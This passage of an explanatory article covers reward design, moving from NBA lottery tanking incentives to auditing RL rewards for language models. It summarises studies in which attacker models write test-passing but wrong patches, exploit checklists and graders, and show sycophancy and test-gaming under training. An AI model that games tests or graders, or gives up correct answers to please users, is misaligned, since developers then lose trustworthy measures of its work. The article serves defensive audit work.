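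At the other end of the group, winning lowers a team's lottery odds. A team that finishes 11th in its conference gets three balls, while one that finishes tenth gets two. Reaching the play-in reduces the chance of the first pick from 8.1 to 5.4 percent and makes the average pick about 1.6 places worse.

In return, the team gets a chance to reach the playoffs. A ninth- or tenth-placed team has to win two games to qualify, which it does a quarter of the time if each game is even. Its number of lottery balls depends on its place going into the play-in, so winning those games doesn't reduce its draft chances any further. Entering the play-in is therefore worthwhile if the playoffs are worth more than four times what the team gives up in the draft. A team that needs the ticket sales may think they are, but one whose best player has just been injured may not.

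The next step up, from ninth to eighth, is less of a problem. The eighth-placed team has two chances to win one game, so at even odds it reaches the playoffs three quarters of the time, compared with a quarter for the ninth-placed team. It gives up one ball if it loses its first game and both if it wins, but the much better chance of qualifying should usually outweigh this loss.

The reform also bans new protections that end at picks 12 through 15. Without the ban, the guarantee for the worst three teams would have created another reason to lose. A team that kept a traded pick only if it landed in the top 12 could have guaranteed that by finishing in the bottom three. Existing protections remain in force.

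A top-eight protection like Utah's is still allowed, but a team with one of the four worst records is no longer certain to keep its pick. The three worst teams would now keep it about 46 percent of the time, and the fourth-worst about 61 percent. A team on the edge of the play-in would keep its pick about 61 percent of the time if it missed the play-in and about 46 percent if it got in. The protection therefore rewards very bad seasons much less than it used to, but teams in the middle of the standings still have a smaller incentive to lose.

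### The first season under the new lottery

In *Watching for drop-outs*, Ziller (2026) predicted before the season that tanking would move up the standings to teams that could reach the play-in but choose not to. He notes that teams have already dropped out of the play-in race to keep protected picks. He doesn't expect every team in the middle of the standings to do this, since trades and the limits on repeated high picks change what each team would gain.

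Other early commentary is mixed. In October, Bellus noted in *How will the new NBA lottery rules affect tanking and team totals?* (2026) that betting markets expected teams to be more evenly matched than the year before. Hoops Habit's *The Nets must exploit the NBA's recent draft lottery changes* (2026) argued that the reform might encourage the Brooklyn Nets to tank, and Orlando Magic Daily's *Orlando Magic's worst-case 2027 scenario comes with one frustrating silver lining* (2026) described 2027 as the right year for Orlando to have a bad season. These are forecasts and fans' advice, not evidence that any team has lost on purpose.

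By early December 2026, the season was only about six weeks old, so it was too early to judge the reform. The incentive at the play-in line will be strongest in spring, when teams know how close they are to it. Researchers could then adapt Fornwagner's test to basketball by checking whether teams around tenth place in their conference cut their best players' minutes. Teams that have traded away their picks would make a useful comparison. Utah, for example, has traded away its 2027 pick, so this time it has no pick of its own to protect by losing.

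## Checking a reward for bad boundaries before training

A designer can find many faults in a reward function before training, because the function can score behaviour that no policy has produced yet. The NBA, by contrast, will need at least a season to learn how teams respond to its new lottery. The following check has six steps, and the first four need no training.

1. List every cap, floor, jump and veto. Include boundaries outside the formula, such as a time limit, a token limit or software that clips rewards.
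2. Score cases just below each boundary, just above it and far beyond it.
3. Write down pairs of outcomes whose right order is obvious, and check that the reward agrees. Then calculate how often a risky choice must succeed to beat the safe one, as Knox and colleagues did for driving.
4. Edit real answers, one change at a time, and score them again. The medical checklists failed this test, because deleting the key recommendation barely lowered the score.
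5. Have a language model search for bad answers that score well.
6. Run a small training trial, look for bunching, and repeat the trial without the boundary.

### A worked audit

Suppose a team trains a reasoning model on mathematics problems with the reward

R = max(c + 0.2·f − P, −0.5)

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and f is 1 for an answer in the required format. The length penalty P is 0 up to 4,000 tokens, rises linearly to 1 at 5,000 and stays at 1 up to the generation limit of 8,000. The example is invented, but its point values are realistic. Countdown-Code, one of the training environments in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives 1.2 for passing the test, 0.2 for a well-formed failure and 0 for anything else.

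The correctness and format rewards are jumps of 1 and 0.2. The length penalty starts at 4,000 tokens, which creates a kink, and reaches its cap at 5,000. The total reward has a floor of −0.5. The last boundary, the 8,000-token limit, isn't in the formula. An answer cut off there has no final result or complete format, so it also earns −0.5.

| Answer | Up to 4,000 tokens | 4,500 | 4,700 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
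|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, formatted | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Correct, unformatted | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, formatted | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, unformatted | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A correct, formatted answer of 5,000 tokens earns 0.2, the same as a short formatted answer that is wrong. A wrong, unformatted answer reaches the reward floor at 4,500 tokens, so there is no further penalty for length. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and longer than 4,700 tokens, they all earn −0.5 and give GRPO no learning signal.

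The format points make the first fault worse. Past 4,800 tokens, a correct answer without the format earns less than 0.2, so it scores lower than a short wrong answer with the format. If the other seven answers in its group are all short, wrong and correctly formatted, GRPO gives the only correct answer an advantage of −2.65.

The third step also includes checking when longer reasoning raises the expected reward despite the penalty. Suppose a short formatted guess is right with probability q, and a longer formatted answer with probability p. Up to 4,700 tokens, the longer answer has the higher expected reward only if p − q is greater than the penalty P. At 4,500 tokens, the extra reasoning must raise the chance of being right by more than 50 percentage points. At 5,000 tokens, the longer answer can never have the higher expected reward, because it gets only 0.2 when it is right, and the short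 guess gets 0.2 even when it is wrong.

### Repairing the reward

The main problem is that the length penalty can grow as large as the point for correctness, and removing the floor would not fix that. Without the floor, wrong answers would keep losing points up to 5,000 tokens, but the tie at 0.2 would remain, and tokens beyond 5,000 would still add no penalty.

A gentler penalty that keeps growing until the hard stop fixes both faults. Let P be 0 up to 4,000 tokens and (ℓ − 4,000) ÷ 10,000 after that, where ℓ is the answer's length. The penalty is then 0.4 at 8,000 tokens, so no answer can score below −0.4 and the team can delete the floor.

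| Answer | Up to 4,000 tokens | 4,500 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, formatted | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Correct, unformatted | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, formatted | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Wrong, unformatted | 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.40 |

Every correct answer now earns at least 0.6 and every wrong one at most 0.2. Reasoning for 5,000 tokens is worthwhile if it raises the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points.

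The fourth step, editing answers, confirms the improvement. The table shows how much each edit changes the reward.

| Edit | Original reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3,000 tokens of repetition to a wrong, unformatted answer of 4,500 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Add 2,000 tokens of repetition to a correct, formatted answer of 5,000 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Replace a correct, formatted answer of 5,000 tokens with a short, formatted wrong guess | 0 | −0.90 |
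| Put a wrong answer of 4,800 tokens into the required format | 0 | +0.20 |

The retest also shows that the jump at the hard stop has grown from 0.7 to 1.2 points. A correct, formatted answer that finishes just in time earns 0.8, and one that runs over earns −0.4. The team should check how many answers reach the hard stop, and raise the limit if many do.

The other problem is that GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. In a group of wrong, formatted answers where only one exceeds 4,000 tokens, it strongly discourages that answer even if the penalty is a hundredth of a point. Such pressure to fail quickly sometimes led to collapse in the experiments on length limits. Here the pressure stops at 4,000 tokens, because all shorter failures with the same format get the same reward. The team can remove the remaining pressure by discarding groups with no correct answer. Exempting wrong answers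 from the penalty would also work, but long failures would again go unpenalized.

### What to look for in a trial run

A small training run can test these predictions. The team should plot the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately. If wrong answers longer than 4,500 tokens become more common under the original reward, that would suggest the floor is the cause. An increase in short, formatted, wrong answers to hard problems would suggest that the model had learned to answer without working through them.

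Under either reward, some answers may cluster just below 4,000 tokens, where the penalty begins. But bunching at kinks tends to be weak, so comparing against a second run without the penalty is a better test than looking for a cluster.

A trial can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. One of the length experiments collapsed only after about 400 steps, and a small model may miss an exploit that a larger one finds.

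### Letting a model search for exploits

The arithmetic above assumes that the scorer marks answers correctly. In practice, the scorer is a test suite or another model, and a policy may learn to produce wrong answers that pass. Most automated audits test for this weakness rather than for bad caps or jumps.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measures how often programming tasks can be exploited. The November 2026 revision covers 49 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. An attacker model read the bug report, some of the tests and the start of the correct fix, then tried to write a patch that passed without solving the problem. Rajan ran each passing patch and the correct fix on the same inputs, and counted a task as exploitable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the fix.

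| Attacker | Exploitable tasks | Different on an input from the fault report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the correct fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The result depends heavily on the attacker, so if a weak attacker finds no problems, that is little evidence that the reward has none. The last row is closer to the situation of a policy in training, which doesn't see the correct fix. The last column is a stricter count, because a patch that differs only on other inputs may still be a valid solution. The tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects.

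Sonnet 4 at first seemed to have exploited 14 tasks, but running the patches beside the correct fix showed that it had passed three of them only by submitting that fix.

Blocking exploits was harder than finding them. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 percent) rejected the correct fix. In a run that didn't screen out such tests, a model judged seven of eight exploitable tasks to be repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Later work in the same paper ran every new test on both the correct fix and the wrong one, and did much better. It produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public training set, although models, not people, had judged those fixes to be wrong.

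These attacks expose behaviour that the tests don't check. Another of Rajan's experiments is closer to a boundary test. Graders for scientific tasks often accept a result within some tolerance, and the reward jumps at the edge of that tolerance. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 tasks, damaged them in known ways, such as scaling them or adding noise, and ran them through the graders. Four graders accepted errors beyond their stated precision, and a fifth accepted an output with essential values missing. A separate AI agent had up to an hour to attack each task. It finished four of these five and failed to exploit any of them. Systematic edits can therefore find loose thresholds that a search for exploits misses.

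### Searching for gaps in a checklist

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to checklists written by a language model. An attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A separate judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the checklist. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the change. The cycle runs up to seven times for each question.

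Given pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, RubricArmor's checklists picked the better answer 77.1 percent of the time, averaged over nine test sets. The strongest alternative scored 74.0 percent, and checklists that a model wrote in one attempt scored 70.1 percent. RubricArmor's accuracy was only 71.7 percent when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers in full. Three models were also trained on rewards from the different checklists, and RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

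RubricArmor finds missing and vague criteria but doesn't test how the criteria combine. An attack succeeds only if the bad answer gets full marks, so the search would overlook an answer that skips one vital item and gets credit for everything else. The weighted sum in the medical checklists allowed such answers. RubricArmor also can't repair a defect that the judge misses.

### Auditing a learned reward model

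Some rewards come from a model trained to predict human preferences, so there is no checklist to revise. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two opponents using such a reward model. The Hacker, a language model, learns to get high scores from it. The Auditor, a small network, learns to use the reward model's internal activity to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from genuine answers. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor judges its answer a likely exploit, so both keep improving.

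The team then trains a new model with the reward

R′ = R × A^γ

where A is the Auditor's estimate of the chance that an answer is genuine, and γ sets how severe the reduction is. On a test set, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ at 2, an answer with the first value keeps 79 percent of its reward and one with the second keeps 4 percent.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

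| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average length of a response | 142 tokens | 341 tokens | 157 tokens |
| Gaming the tests in coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

Helpfulness barely fell, from 79.2 with ordinary training to 78.6 with the Auditor, and more of the code was correct. The Auditor has error rates between about 4 and 9 percent and needs access to the reward model's internals.

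This audit looks for mistaken preferences, not boundaries, but the second step of the check is worth applying to its formula. Multiplying a negative reward by a small number moves it up towards zero. An answer with a reward of −2 and an A of 0.21 would end up at about −0.09, so the Auditor's suspicion would raise its reward. A team that adopts the formula should first make sure that its rewards can't be negative.

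### Hardening the programs that grade agents

An agent that works at a computer may be able to interfere with the program that grades it. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first move the grader to a separate environment that receives only the agent's output. One model then attacks the grader with a full view of its code, and another repairs each weakness. A repair must pass three checks:

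- A reviewer confirms that it doesn't weaken the grader or change the task.
- Known honest solutions still pass.
- A model that hasn't seen the task before can still solve it.

A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, made the repairs, and the result was tested with stronger models. The table shows Claude Opus 5's success rates per attempt on 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench.

| Type of attempt | Original grader | Separate environment | After repairs |
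|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with a view of the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Today's models can therefore help prepare graders for stronger models, but an attacker that can read the graders' code still beats them most of the time. Checking the repairs matters here, as it did in Rajan's audit. Without those checks, the success rate of honest attempts fell to 71.2 percent because many repairs blocked good solutions along with bad ones.

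Hardening a grader blocks ways to bypass it, but it wouldn't reveal the tie at 5,000 tokens in the worked audit. The grader works correctly there, and the error is in the reward arithmetic.

### Continuing the audit during training

Some exploits will survive any search. A stricter check often exists but is impractical to run on every answer, so Li and colleagues studied which passing answers to send to it. In a group of 16, an exploit gets an advantage of 3.75 if all the other answers are ordinary failures, but only 0.97 if it is one of eight that pass. They therefore check the groups with the fewest passing answers first.

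On programming problems, this brought exploits close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With groups in random order and the same budget rule, 36 to 52 percent of answers were still exploits late in training.

The reward for a caught exploit matters too. Suppose that every passing answer in a Countdown-Code group is an exploit, and all the others are well-formed failures worth 0.2. If the team lowers the reward for caught exploits to 0.2, all the rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. Li and colleagues instead lower it to −0.8, which is as far below the reward for an ordinary failure as the exploits' original reward was above it. GRPO then pushes the model away from the exploits as strongly as it would have pushed the model towards them.

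### Adding guidance without changing the best policy

Designers often add a reward because the main one comes too rarely to learn from, but each addition can create a new fault. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer whose main reward is for scoring goals. If it also earns points for getting the ball, those points can add up to more than the goals are worth.

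Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. A move from state s to state s′ then adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping.

Suppose a delivery robot's potential is minus its distance from the goal in metres, and γ is 1. Each metre towards the goal adds 1 point and each metre away subtracts 1, so driving back and forth earns nothing. If the robot got a bonus for approaching but no matching loss for retreating, it could earn points forever by driving back and forth without arriving.

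The method works because the potentials in the middle of a path cancel. After T steps, the additions have a discounted sum of

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The policy doesn't affect the first state, and if γ is below 1 and the task never ends, the other term shrinks to zero. Every policy's total then shifts by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, can make a worse policy score highest in some environment.

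In tasks that do end, the designer must handle the final state carefully. CARLA's 1 point per metre of progress looks like potential-based shaping, with minus the remaining distance as the potential. On a 1-kilometre trip, a crash halfway leaves the potential at −500, so shaping adds −500 + 1,000 = 500 points, while a parked car gets 0. The designer can keep shaping from favouring the crash by setting the potential to zero whenever an episode ends. Shaping then adds 1,000 points for a crash, an arrival or a timeout, and only the main reward differs between them.

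Clipping also breaks the guarantee. If software limits the reward on each step to between −1 and 1, the delivery robot can approach in three steps of 1 metre, which earns 3 points, and retreat in a single step of 3 metres, which loses only 1 point. Each round trip then earns 2 points.

Potential-based shaping can't repair a bad reward, because it preserves the order of policies even when that order is wrong. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora showed that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the learner's initial estimates of future reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that how much shaping helps depends on the initial estimates and the main reward, and that adding a constant to every potential can make it help more. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful work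 on robots has used simpler additions to the reward, which aren't guaranteed to preserve the order of policies.

Shaping does little for language models that get one reward for a whole answer. All the answers in a GRPO group start from the same question, so if the final potential is zero, the shaping terms would add the same total to each answer, and GRPO would remove it by subtracting the group's mean. The 0.2 points for format in the worked audit are different because they stay in the total and can change which answer ranks higher.

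### Measuring how much two rewards differ

Subtracting the old scores from the new ones is a misleading way to measure how much a repair changed a reward, because doubling every reward changes all the scores but not the ranking of policies.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which requires no training. It first cancels out any potential-based shaping in the two rewards. It then scores a sample of steps with both and calculates the correlation ρ between the scores. The distance is

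√((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

which is 0 for rewards in perfect agreement, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. A small distance guarantees that the best policy under one reward does nearly as well as possible under the other, but only if the sample covers the steps that the best policies take.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a simulated maze. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. The table compares how far Mirage and a reward model that had learned the task well each are from the true reward.

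| Source of the sample | Mirage | Good learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| An expert policy | 0.00005 | 0.034 |
| A mixture of both | 0.397 | 0.026 |

Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.5 for policies trained on the learned reward, even though Mirage looks like the better reward in the first two samples. Only the mixture visited the misleading spot often enough to expose the problem. A jump or floor that the current policy rarely reaches can stay hidden in the same way.

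*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) improves on EPIC with a family of distance measures that also ignore reward differences that average out over an action's possible results. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. It sets an upper and a lower limit on the worst loss from optimizing the wrong reward, as a share of the range of possible outcomes. Skalse and colleagues proved that EPIC sets neither limit. On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

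The proofs assume a finite number of states, and estimates from samples can be far off. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 when it should have been 0. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71, so the measure still ranked the rewards correctly. This makes it better for comparing several candidates than for deciding whether one is close enough.

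Both measures compare one reward with another, and a designer rarely has the true reward in a form that software can compute. The designer could instead compare the original and repaired rewards from the worked audit, but the result would depend on which answers were used. The two rewards are identical up to 4,000 tokens, so if the untrained model never writes more than that, a sample of its answers would give a distance of zero. The designer would have to add longer answers by hand to see any difference.
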